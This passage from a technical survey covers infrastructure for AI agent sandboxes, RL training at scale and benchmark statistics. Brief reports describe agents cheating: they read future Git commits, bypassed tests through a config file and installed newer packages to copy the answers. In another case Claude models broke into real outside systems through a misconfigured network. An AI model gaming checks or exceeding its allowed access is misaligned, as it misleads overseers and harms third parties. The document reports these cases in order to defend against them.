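Epoch AI found that many task layers still duplicated each other. The one for django-13371 took up 330 MB, of which 291 MB was the project's Git history, which is nearly the same for every Django task. Moving the code download into the shared environment layer cut the task layer to 40 MB. If all 850 Django tasks were like this one, their task layers would shrink from about 280 GB to 34 GB. For one task from the plotting library Matplotlib, moving typesetting and video software to the shared layer cut the task layer from 1,900 MB to 110 MB.

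These and other changes shrank the full set to 67 GiB and SWE-bench Verified from 189 GiB to 30 GiB. Epoch AI could then run Verified on one machine with 32 processors in 62 to 73 minutes. However, it limited each rollout to 300,000 tokens, far fewer than many current agents use.

LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) describes putting each project's tasks in date order and storing only what changed from one to the next. By the company's own measurements, this reduced SWE-bench Verified from 240 GiB to 31 GiB, or to 5 GiB as a compressed archive.

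LogicStar rejected the simpler method of storing the latest version of a project and rewinding it for each task. Rewinding can leave later commits in the Git history, including the real fix, and agents have used them to cheat. Epoch AI's images rewind a newer copy, as the original images did. Epoch AI recognized the risk but thought models at the time were unlikely to exploit it.

SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* recommends allowing at least 120 GB of disk space. People with little disk space can delete the task images and rebuild them when needed, but rebuilding makes evaluations slower.

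### Repository tasks without containers

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses no container images. It gives each task a private directory and prevents the task's processes from opening files elsewhere. The directory holds the project's code and a set of Python packages, typically about 100 MB, while all tasks share the host's other software.

This cut the storage for SWE-smith, a training set of 50,000 tasks with artificial bugs, from 295 GB to 13.5 GB, and for SWE-bench Verified from 605 GB to 89 GB. The 605 GB figure is much higher than Epoch AI's 189 GiB or LogicStar's 240 GiB for the same 500 tasks, perhaps because it includes shared layers more than once.

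With 128 environments running at once, setup took about 24 seconds on average, compared with 89 seconds for containers. The heavy load caused much of that delay. When started one at a time, Amazon's containers took a median of 2.2 seconds.

With 256 environments on one machine, setup took 116 seconds, nearly as long as the 124 seconds with containers, because the environments were competing for the disk and processors. The average rollout took 551 seconds, compared with 431 seconds with containers. Spreading the same 256 environments over two machines cut setup to about 21 seconds.

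The method isolates tasks less strictly than containers do, so it is a poor choice for untrusted code, and it can't run tasks that modify the kernel. Some tests also didn't work in it, and Yuan and colleagues removed or ignored them. As a result, their checker passed 7 patches from one model and 11 from another that failed in the official containers. This raised the models' scores by 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points, which may not matter much for training but could change a close ranking.

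### Images for websites and desktops

WebArena needs only six sites for its 812 tasks, but each site has its own software and data. In February 2026, *WebArena Verified* released container images up to 92% smaller than the originals and reduced the map site from five containers to one. The map and Wikipedia sites still require separate data downloads.

A desktop image contains a complete operating system and its programs. XLANG Lab cut the OSWorld image from 50 GB to 25 GB, which lowered costs and helped with programs being slow to start for the first time in the cloud.

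Each desktop in *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with about 24 GB, so 128 complete copies would fill roughly 3 TB. *OSGym* instead uses copy-on-write, in which all the desktops read the same stored image and the machine saves a separate copy of a block of data only when a desktop changes it. This reduced disk use by 88%, which would bring the 3 TB down to about 370 GB, and made preparing a disk 37 times as fast.

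### Copying an image or loading it on demand

Even a well-compressed image has to reach the machine that will run it. Usually, the machine downloads and unpacks the whole image before starting the container. With on-demand loading, the container starts almost immediately, and the machine fetches file contents from shared storage when a program first reads them.

Programs may never need most of the data in a container image. In the images that Huang and colleagues sampled, programs read only 4.2% to 13.3% of the data. The Java images averaged 12.1 GB, of which programs read about 1.1 GB.

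One test compared loading container images on demand with copying whole images first, using a real evaluation workload and 8,192 containers on ten machines. With on-demand loading, all the tasks finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as when the images were already on the machines. Copying whole images first took over 60 minutes, or 1.71 times as long. On-demand loading also wrote about 700 GB to each machine's disk instead of more than 1,600 GB, a reduction of 57%.

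Keeping images from earlier jobs on the machines would also avoid the download, but DeepSeek has too many images to do this. In one week its containers and microVMs used more than 130 TB of stored files, and the median container image served only three sandboxes in a job. A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified is small enough to keep on every machine, so on-demand loading would help less after the first run.

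On-demand loading can also shift the wait from startup to the rollout itself, as happened with LibreOffice on OSWorld's cloud machines. It works well for DeepSeek partly because the company has fast shared storage. Amazon decided against it because every machine would have needed extra software.

DeepSeek also stores the scaffold and its tools in separate layers, so updating a scaffold means replacing one layer instead of rebuilding every image that contains it. In another test, a job took 79 minutes when every sandbox unpacked the code and tools separately. Attaching them as ready-made layers cut that to 45 minutes.

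### How many sandboxes fit on one machine

If every sandbox reserves a fixed amount of processor capacity and memory, whichever runs out first sets the limit:

sandboxes per machine = the smaller of (available processors ÷ processors per sandbox) and (available memory ÷ memory per sandbox), rounded down

Yan and colleagues report how many sandboxes, each with 2 processors and 8 GiB of memory, fit on one of Amazon's 96-processor machines. After the machine's own software takes its share, there are enough processors for 46 sandboxes but only enough memory for 21. Those 21 reserve 42 processors, and most of the others sit idle for lack of memory. Running 500 sandboxes at once would take 24 machines, although 11 would have enough processors.

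Adding memory is often the cheapest way to host more desktops. Qin and colleagues fit 36 desktops on a machine with 96 processors and 192 GB of memory, at $2.10 per desktop per day. A similar machine with 768 GB costs about a third more in total but holds 128 desktops, which lowers the daily cost to $0.78 each. With an older processor, the cost fell to $0.23.

These prices assume that the machine runs as many environments as it can hold. Even so, renting a desktop for a day costs very little compared with running Claude Opus 4.8 on an *OSWorld 2.0* task, which cost about $72 on average.

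### Promising more than the machine has

The 128 desktops have less than one processor each, which works because they are rarely all busy at once. DeepSeek has gone much further, running up to 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers on one machine by allocating them more resources than the machine has, which is called overcommitting. About 90% of its sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, because they spend so much time waiting for the model.

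DeepSeek's machines have about 1.6 TB of memory on average. If every container had the 4 GB limit in one of the company's code examples, 3,200 containers could together use about 13 TB. That count is the highest DeepSeek has reported, not a daily norm. On one machine that Huang and colleagues followed for a day, containers peaked at 1,048 and microVMs at 524.

Memory is harder to overcommit than processors. A waiting sandbox leaves the processor free for others, but it keeps its files and programs in memory. MicroVMs also waste memory by duplicating data. When several read the same file, the host may keep one copy and each microVM another. DeepSeek lets them all read the host's copy. In a test with a real training workload, this cut peak memory use by 40.2%, but peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%.

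A host can also reclaim memory that a microVM has stopped using. Normally, the host keeps a program's memory reserved after the program ends, because the microVM doesn't report that the memory is free. DeepSeek has each microVM report free memory and clear out file data it hasn't used recently. This reduced average memory use by 21.2% but barely changed the peak. Since a machine runs out of memory at the peak, sharing files seems to help more with fitting extra sandboxes on a host.

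*Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) argues that the host can't reclaim memory well because it can't distinguish unused memory left by a finished command from unused memory belonging to a scaffold that is waiting for the model. If the host moves both to disk, it needlessly saves the finished command's data. If it reduces the microVM's memory while the scaffold waits, the next command may stall or fail.

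Their system gives each substantial tool call its own region of memory, and the host can discard the whole region when the call ends. During long waits for the model, the host can move the scaffold's memory to disk and bring it back when the model replies. On six Terminal-Bench tasks, memory use fell by 34% to 45%, depending on the scaffold, and running time rose by 1% to 5%. The test replayed one recorded trajectory per task with each scaffold, so the savings on a full benchmark could be quite different.

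Overcommitting can slow every sandbox on a machine if too many are busy at once. Huang and colleagues measured this with a chess program that has to respond quickly. When other sandboxes used half the machine's processor capacity, each of the program's steps took 45.2% longer. Giving the program priority made little difference, because other work still ran on the same processor cores. Keeping unrelated work off those cores reduced the slowdown to 17.3%.

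In a benchmark, a delay like this could push a correct solution past its time limit. Amazon avoids the problem by never overcommitting, which leaves many processors unused. OSGym allows some overcommitting but does not start another desktop if less than 10% of the machine's memory, or less than 8 GB, is free.

### Resets and snapshots

Copy-on-write also makes resets efficient. The harness deletes the blocks that the agent changed and starts the next rollout from the untouched image. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a training system that typically works this way and can run more than 2,000 Linux, Windows or macOS virtual machines at once.

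Resetting the disk is enough for a task that starts from stored files. If a task starts with a document open and the cursor on a particular line, the harness has to recreate that state or restore it from a snapshot that includes memory. *OS-Wizard* (2026) saves each desktop's disk and memory as a pair. Both must come from the same moment, because an open program may depend on a file that an older copy of the disk doesn't have.

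A snapshot that includes memory also saves the time it takes to boot the system and open programs. *Aquifer* (2026) describes restoring snapshots as the main way to shorten microVM startup. But saving the memory of a desktop with 8 GiB, the default in *OS-Wizard*, could add several gigabytes to each snapshot.

Researchers can use snapshots to try several continuations from the same point. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) copies a virtual machine before a subtask so that parallel attempts start from identical conditions. *TClone* (2026) copies a running desktop and uses copy-on-write for both its memory and its files. On OSWorld tasks, this was faster than saving and restoring the programs or cloning the whole virtual machine.

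When a training job stops, DeepSeek saves a snapshot of each microVM's memory to disk, shuts the microVM down and restores it when the next request arrives. For containers, it freezes the processes and moves their memory to disk.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo what the agent did outside the sandbox, such as sending an email to a real address or changing a record on a live website.

### Network rules

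A microVM protects the host's kernel, but it doesn't stop an agent from attacking a website over an open connection. The harness therefore needs separate rules about which addresses a sandbox can reach.

Blocking all network access is the safest rule, but it breaks tasks that download software or contact a server, including some in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek sets permissions for each task. In one example, the agent can use PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, but not its JavaScript equivalent.

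Even a permitted site can contain the answer. DeepSeek's agents installed newer releases of packages to look for the features they were supposed to write, and used a download service for the programming language Go to get code from GitHub. Reflection can direct package requests to its own copies or to selected snapshots of a package source. A snapshot from before the feature was added would stop agents from installing a release that contains it.

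At Amazon, blocking outgoing traffic and restricting incoming connections raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 seconds to 3.7 seconds. The incoming restriction matters because an unrelated program on the same network had been able to run commands inside sandboxes, and could have changed an agent's files or grade.

A rule in a configuration file protects nothing unless software enforces it. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labeled as having no internet access and found that all six could reach the internet, because the software that started them had never installed the block. In 2026 tests described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), a misconfigured internet connection let Claude models break into real outside systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation. Amazon now runs a small program inside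 each grading sandbox that tries to connect to the internet and compares the result with the intended setting.

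## Running thousands of environments to produce training data

A benchmark run needs a few hundred or a few thousand rollouts, while training an agent can take millions in the same kinds of repositories, websites and desktops. Companies built many of the systems in the previous section mainly for training, and often run their evaluations on the same machines. The main difference is that training software uses the scores to change the model, while researchers running an evaluation average them.

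### How scores change the model

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The training system starts several attempts, called rollouts, at the same task, each in a separate sandbox. A checker scores every rollout, usually with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The system then adjusts the model to make the outputs from better rollouts more likely and those from worse ones less likely. The process repeats with the adjusted model on the next tasks.

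A common method compares each attempt with the others in its group. Du and colleagues, who train coding agents this way, calculate an "advantage" for each attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) ÷ (std(r) + δ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Training makes an attempt's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

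If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first attempt had succeeded, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would each get −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect. One reward covers the whole attempt, so the useless steps in a successful attempt also become more likely.

If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance that G independent attempts give a mixed result is:

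P(mixed) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 95% of the time, and 15% for one it solves 2% of the time.

Most tasks are too hard or too easy to be useful for training. When Du and colleagues had a model try each task in their pool four times, it never solved 72.7% of them and always solved 13.4%. They kept 2,699 tasks with mixed results. In a smaller comparison, a model trained on such tasks improved, while one trained on a random sample from the unscreened pool did not. Tasks also stop being useful as the model improves. In one run, the share of groups of attempts at the same task with no variation in results rose from 44.7% to 51.4%.

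Training on the 2,699 tasks raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 64.0% to 70.4% in the OpenHands scaffold. Gains like this may not carry over to another scaffold. Du and colleagues also tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another team had trained from a newer Qwen model. It scored 3.4 points higher than that model in Claude Code but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands.

Checker errors do more damage in training than in a benchmark. A false success in a benchmark raises one score, but in training it makes the model more likely to repeat the behavior that the checker wrongly accepted. To reduce this risk, Reflection has a second model review some of the rollouts that pass the automated tests, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. This model can overrule a pass before the reward reaches the training system.

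### One repository rollout at Amazon

Sandman, the service that Yan and colleagues built at Amazon, supplies sandboxes to training jobs. It runs on a Kubernetes cluster that several teams share. Kubernetes is a program that assigns containers to machines.

A rollout begins when a worker program in the training job picks up a task, such as a repository with a bug, and requests a sandbox. The request specifies the task's image and the processors and memory it needs. Sandman passes the request to Kubernetes, which chooses a machine and starts the container. A small program inside the container waits for commands. Sandman hands over the sandbox only after that program responds to a health check.

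The model, running on GPUs elsewhere in the cluster, then writes a tool call, and the program in the sandbox carries it out. The program keeps one command-line session open, so the agent's current directory and any servers it has started carry over to the next command. A command that does nothing takes a median of 2 milliseconds, so the connection adds almost no delay.

When the agent stops, the training job grades its patch in a second sandbox, as described in "Scoring a finished rollout". The patch leaves out test configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. If the grading sandbox breaks down, the job tries again. A patch that fails the tests or can't be applied scores zero. Sandman then deletes both sandboxes, and the worker sends the reward to the GPUs that train the model.

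In two weeks of October 2026, Sandman created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs, or about 26,000 per run. The runs used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so a trained model's score on those tasks would be a poor measure of its ability to fix unfamiliar bugs.

Sandman peaked at 11,858 simultaneous sandboxes during a later increase in production jobs. Those sandboxes were unusually small, with a tenth of a processor and 128 MiB of memory each, compared with 2 processors and 8 GiB for a typical coding task. Sandman can therefore start and track that many sandboxes, but hosting as many coding agents would take far more hardware.

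### DeepSeek's platform

DeepSeek runs sandboxes on a much larger scale. Its platform consists of several units, and Huang and colleagues describe one with about 160 machines and 30,000 processor cores. That unit creates about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. At peak, it runs around 380,000 at once, or roughly 2,400 per machine.

Demand is uneven. Three million sandboxes a day is an average of about 35 per second, but at its busiest the unit creates more than 5,000 per second. If each sandbox lasted 30 minutes on average, about 62,000 would be running at a typical moment, a sixth of the peak number running at once.

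To place a new sandbox, DeepSeek's software first rules out machines that are unhealthy or lack the necessary hardware. It then picks a few of the remaining machines at random and chooses the least loaded of them. It picks at random because its load information is always slightly out of date. If it chose the least loaded machine in the whole cluster, it could send thousands of requests to the same machine during a burst before the next update showed that the machine was full. Each machine also checks its own capacity and can reject a sandbox, in which case the software tries another machine.

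DeepSeek sends some new requests to rented cloud machines when its own machines are more than 80% busy. Only container tasks whose files are already in the cloud can go there.

### Handling bursts of requests

A training job often needs its sandboxes all at once. A single job at DeepSeek can request up to 32,000. In one group of Amazon's runs, requests averaged 1.8 per second but reached 132 in one second when two runs started together.

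A burst of requests for new containers can cause failures even when plenty of processors and memory are free. Each container needs approval, a machine and a network address from services that the whole cluster shares. One evaluation that sent requests without a limit disrupted these services for Yan and colleagues and for other teams. Across another group of 39 runs, only 69.5% of attempts to start an agent got a sandbox, because approval problems affected 12 of the runs. In the other 27 runs, 99.7% of attempts got one.

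Sandman now limits how fast each job sends requests and retries the ones that Kubernetes refuses. It also spreads new sandboxes over many machines. In a test with 1,000 sandboxes, this put no more than three on any machine, and every sandbox got a network address on the first attempt. With Kubernetes' default placement, one machine received 65 sandboxes, and 254 sandboxes failed to get an address on the first attempt.

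In a larger test, 16 programs requested 10,000 small sandboxes at the same time. Sandman had all of them running commands within 308 seconds. Agent-sandbox, an open-source alternative, took 547 seconds after Yan and colleagues tuned it. With its default settings, agent-sandbox delivered only 1,124 working sandboxes. Adding retries raised this to 6,459, and limiting the request rate as well raised it to 10,000.

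Those results strongly support limiting the request rate. Sandman's lead over the tuned alternative is less certain, because each timing comes from a single run and the researchers had spent more effort tuning their own system. When they repeated the test without network rules, Sandman took 237 to 282 seconds and agent-sandbox took 259 to 301.

A team can also start sandboxes before a job needs them. At Amazon, this cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds. But the sandboxes reserved 2.46 times as much processor time, mostly while idle, and training did not become measurably faster after the first step. Sandman therefore creates sandboxes on demand by default.

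### Interrupted training jobs

DeepSeek regularly interrupts training jobs to make better use of its GPUs. The scaffold used to run on the same machines as the model, so an interruption destroyed the scaffold's record of the rollout but left the sandbox intact, with all the agent's edits.

To resume the rollout, the system returned the recorded result of each command in the agent's log instead of running the command again, because a second run could change the outcome. For example, a command that adds a line to a file would add it a second time.

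Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the scaffold has run in its own sandbox, and a separate container manages the rollout. Neither uses the GPU machines, so both survive an interruption to the training job. While the GPUs are unavailable, the platform pauses the sandboxes to free their memory, as described in the previous section. When the GPUs become available again, the training job reconnects and the agent continues where it stopped.

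### Sandboxes that keep running unused

An abandoned sandbox does no work but still occupies a machine. Yan and colleagues found three ways in which this happens:

- The program that requested the sandbox gives up while it is still starting.
- Kubernetes creates the sandbox but returns an error, so the program assumes that it doesn't exist.
- The program tries to delete the sandbox, but the request fails or the reply gets lost, and the program assumes that it worked.

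The first case can become severe under load, because a program that stops waiting for a sandbox usually requests another. In one stress test, 5,904 abandoned sandboxes remained until the job shut down. At the peak, at least 4,181 more sandboxes were running than the agents could use. At 8 GiB each, typical for a coding sandbox, the extra sandboxes would have taken up about 33,000 GiB of memory.

Sandman now keeps track of every sandbox it has requested. If a sandbox becomes ready after its program has left, Sandman deletes it or keeps it for a later request. After an error, Sandman checks whether the sandbox exists, and it retries each deletion until Kubernetes confirms that the sandbox is gone. In a test that cancelled requests at random moments, Sandman and agent-sandbox left nothing running. OpenSandbox, another open-source system, left sandboxes running for 191 of 215 cancelled requests,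 though by default it would have removed them after ten minutes.

DeepSeek also relies on expiry times. In one of its code examples, a container stops after five minutes without activity. Expiry times stop abandoned sandboxes whatever the cause, but a short limit could also stop a sandbox whose agent is waiting for a slow model.

### Slow rollouts and idle GPUs

The simplest way to organize training is to run a batch of rollouts, wait for all of them to finish, update the model and start the next batch. This leaves the training GPUs idle until the slowest rollout ends. In the job with 31 stalls described earlier, that wait was typically 39 minutes.

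Asynchronous training avoids this by using some GPUs to run the model for the agents while others train it on finished rollouts. When one rollout ends, another starts immediately.

Du and colleagues ran asynchronous and synchronous training for 7.5 hours each. The asynchronous run updated the model seven times and the synchronous run three times. Part of the gap came from differences in the GPUs. After correcting for these, they estimate that an update took 1.0 hour with asynchronous training and 1.9 hours with synchronous training.

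Even so, the training GPUs in their asynchronous runs spent 40.8% of the time waiting for rollouts with OpenHands and 66.1% with Claude Code. In three groups of Amazon's runs, the figure was 65% to 78%. Faster sandbox creation would reduce this only slightly. Yan and colleagues traced what held up 3,734 updates and found that waiting for an agent's sandbox accounted for at most 0.9% of the time, and waiting for a newly created grading sandbox for 4.5% to 6.8%.

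Assigning more GPUs to rollouts should help more. Reflection used up to 8,576 GPUs to run its Beam model for agents and 1,920 to train it.

### Learning from an older model's work

In asynchronous training, the training GPUs may update the model several times before a long rollout finishes, so the rollout shows how an older version behaved. A change that would have improved that version may not improve the current one.

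A common correction gives each piece of text a weight:

weight = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

If the older model had a 20% chance of writing a token and the current one has a 30% chance, the weight is 1.5. Very large weights can make training unstable, so systems usually limit them. If the chance rose from 1% to 5%, the weight would be 5, but with a limit of 2, the token would count only twice as much as usual.

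Developers can also limit the age of the data. Du and colleagues allow a difference of one update between the model that produced a rollout and the one that learns from it. In *Mage-VL-Cowork*, Microsoft's Mage team (2026) allow three and cap the weights at 2. Their data was 2.71 updates old on average, close to the maximum, or roughly 26 minutes at about nine and a half minutes per update. Reinforcement learning still raised their small desktop agent's score on the repaired OSWorld from 55.8% to 66.0%, although fresher data might have worked better.

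Reflection sets no firm limit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes replacing the model while agents are working, even partway through a reply, so one rollout can contain text from several versions. The system records which version generated each token.

Those records show that the largest source of outdated data was the variation in how long attempts at the same task took, with some taking much longer than others. This weakens the comparison in the advantage formula, since an attempt may look better than the others partly because a newer model produced it. Reflection started more rollouts when the training GPUs were idle and fewer when the data was getting old. In tests before the main run, starting more rollouts than the GPUs could handle slowed each one without producing more data.

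### Choices in Beam and InfiX-V1

The company InfiX AI made some different choices for its model, which *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes.

| | Beam | InfiX-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported scale | More than 100 million rollouts in four weeks | More than 100,000 sandboxes in training and evaluation |
| Isolation | gVisor, with microVMs for tasks that need them | A microVM for every task |
| Supply of sandboxes | Several clusters, with repeated attempts at a task sent to the same one if possible | A pool that grows and shrinks with demand |
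| Rollouts still running at an update | Continue, even if the model changes during a reply | Can pause between actions and resume after the update |

Pausing between actions is simpler because each reply comes from a single model. InfiX AI also stops the task's clock during the pause, so the agent doesn't lose working time. But a paused sandbox makes no progress, and Reflection would have lost more work to a pause than InfiX AI because it had thousands of GPUs producing rollouts.

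The difference in scale also explains why Reflection uses several clusters. Its jobs requested sandboxes faster than a single Kubernetes cluster could create them. Reflection sends repeated attempts at a task to the same cluster, where the task's image is more likely to be stored already, and uses another cluster if that one is too busy. DeepSeek can choose machines at random because they all load files from shared storage.

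Both companies keep the sandboxes separate from the GPUs. At InfiX AI, the two are on different networks, and a program between them receives each request in full before passing it on. In stress tests with large messages, this eliminated delivery failures.

### Desktop environments

Training a desktop agent is harder because most systems give each rollout a full virtual machine. *ComputerRL* (2025) reports that OSWorld's virtual machines slowed down, froze and lost their network addresses when many ran at once. OSWorld also had no built-in way to spread them over several machines. The redesigned version in *ComputerRL* can run several thousand desktops.

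The OSGym system by Qin and colleagues was designed for desktops from the start. It launches its desktops before a job begins, then resets and reuses them. Each desktop has its own manager program, which restarts it after a crash without affecting the others. In one test, 1,024 desktops produced about 1,420 short rollouts per minute, excluding setup. Renting the machines cost $43.

OSGym retries an action that fails because of a lost connection or a timeout, up to ten times by default. This keeps a brief fault from ruining a rollout, but if the action was a click that did reach the program, a second click could undo it. Sandman sends each command only once for this reason.

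Developers differ widely in how much hardware they give each desktop. The Mage team ran 1,120 desktops on 70 machines and gave each desktop 8 virtual processors and 4 GiB of memory. These allocations total twice as many virtual processors as the machines have. Each machine starts at most four desktops at a time to limit the load from startup. *MintAct* (2026) describes desktops with 10 processor cores and 40 GB of memory each, about ten times as much memory as Mage's desktops. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a system with nearly 100,000 virtual processors for tens of thousands of desktops, or at most about five per desktop on average.

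Running desktops could add roughly 5% to 46% to the GPU cost of a training run, compared with 1.7% to 4.0% for the containers in Amazon's coding runs. The desktop estimate is based on a run in *CUA-Gym* (2026) that used 2,000 virtual machines and 192 GPUs for about five days, or 23,040 GPU-hours. The GPUs would cost about $46,000 at $2 an hour each. The desktops would cost between $2,300 and $21,000 at the $0.23 to $2.10 per desktop per day that Qin and colleagues measured.

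## How chance and hardware move the scores

Training spreads its lessons over so many rollouts that one lucky success makes little difference. A benchmark score often rests on a single rollout per task, and the same agent would probably get a different score if researchers ran it again. Scores vary for three main reasons:

- The designers could have chosen other tasks of the same kind, and the agent might have done better or worse on those.
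- An agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time by chance.
- Machines and outside services differ. A sandbox may run out of memory, a model server may slow down, or a website may change.

### The standard error of a score

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The standard error estimates how far a score typically falls from the agent's average over that whole pool. If the agent attempts each of n tasks once and solves a share p of them:

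standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so its interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 20.6% on the 108 tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* has a standard error of 3.9 points, so its interval runs from 13.0% to 28.2%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

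The formula accounts for the choice of tasks and chance, but not for unsuitable machines or checker errors. It also assumes that the tasks are independent. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and an agent that fails one version of a template may well fail the others. If all versions of a template always passed or failed together, the benchmark would be about as informative as 241 independent tasks, and the standard error at a score of 50% would be at least 3.2 points instead of 1.8. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

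### What repeated attempts can fix

If the agent attempts every task K times, the standard error becomes:

standard error = √((V_tasks + V_chance/K)/n)

V_tasks measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task. V_chance measures how much the result varies between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts shrink only V_chance, because they provide no information about tasks outside the benchmark.

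In an example from Miller, the agent's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across tasks, which makes V_tasks 1/12 and V_chance 1/6. On 500 tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 points with one attempt per task and 1.6 with four. More attempts could never reduce it below 1.3.

Repeated runs improve the precision of some agents' scores even less. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes five repeated runs of a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance, so unlimited attempts at each task would reduce the standard error by only about 12%.

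A common mistake is to count five attempts at each of 99 problems as 495 independent results. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) checked the resulting confidence intervals for 14 systems that write code and found that they were typically about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about similar problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those exact problems.

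The right margin of error therefore depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that a margin covering only the variation between runs is enough only if researchers care about the specific tasks in the benchmark. Usually the tasks stand for a wider ability, so the margin should also account for the choice of tasks. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 64.8%, with a margin of 3.1 points that reflects only the variation between runs. If that is a 95% margin based on five attempts per task, including the choice of the 66 tasks would widen it to roughly 10 points.

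### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Wide margins on two scores don't rule out a clear difference between the agents. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard tasks, both agents lose points, and much of that error cancels out when researchers compare their results task by task. This is a paired comparison. Suppose only agent A solves b of the tasks and only agent B solves c of them:

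difference = (b − c)/n

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Suppose agent A solves 400 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 385, a difference of 3 percentage points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.6 points, so the difference could easily be luck. But if 30 tasks were solved only by A and 15 only by B, the paired standard error is 1.3 points. The difference is then 2.2 standard errors, which is statistically significant by the usual test.

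Even this method can't distinguish between many leaderboard entries. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied a paired test to the top 30 entries on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which date from before 2026. The top two each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. None of the 29 pairs of neighboring entries differed significantly. Neighbors typically had different results on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by only one task. A significant difference would have required a gap of about 16.

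Of the 435 pairs of entries in the leaderboard's top 30, 194 differed significantly, but only 41 did after correcting for the number of comparisons. The leaderboard supports sorting the entries into two or three broad groups better than ranking them from 1 to 30.

Repeated attempts are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing removes much of the error from task choice, and Wang found that most of the remaining error is usually due to chance. In one comparison of two models during training, the better one led by 1.7 standard errors on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive saved versions raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

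### 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured chance directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They ran three models in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token). They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories and used 25.58 billion tokens.

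The gap between an agent's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The table shows four of the twelve configurations.

| Model | Scaffold | Temperature | Average | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
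| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

Chance alone can raise DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.6% to 37.0% between runs, so a developer could mistake luck for the effect of a new prompt. Publishing only the best result also inflates the score. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, so reporting the best of three runs would add about 1.3 points on average.

Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, repeated runs can differ because small rounding differences in the computation can change which token is most likely. In one pair of rollouts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a Django task, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first agent searched a single file and put its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and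 solved the task.

Lowering the temperature can also change the ability researchers are trying to measure. DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent fell from 31.4% at temperature 1.0 to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's barely changed.

The number of runs each agent needs depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the difference to detect, Δ:

runs per agent ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

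The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. One pass through SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935 with leading models, so 36 runs of each agent would cost more than $50,000 in total, and the result would apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks.

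The models in this study are much weaker than the current best. For an agent that solves 97% of the tasks, chance could give the score a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points. Scores can vary much more on newer benchmarks, where the best agents score 40% to 65%.

### Average success, one success and success every time

An agent's average score can stay stable while its results on individual tasks change from run to run. Yang and colleagues ran their 2024 agent six times on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Its score stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, but it solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of GLM-5.1 gave almost the same overall score, but on 16 of the 32 test cases the model passed in some runs and failed in others.

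Three measures describe such results. Suppose an agent attempts each of N tasks m times and succeeds cᵢ times on task i. C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a.

average success: pass@1 = (1/N) × Σᵢ cᵢ/m

at least one success in k attempts: pass@k = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k)/C(m, k)]

success in all k attempts: pass^k = (1/N) × Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k)/C(m, k)

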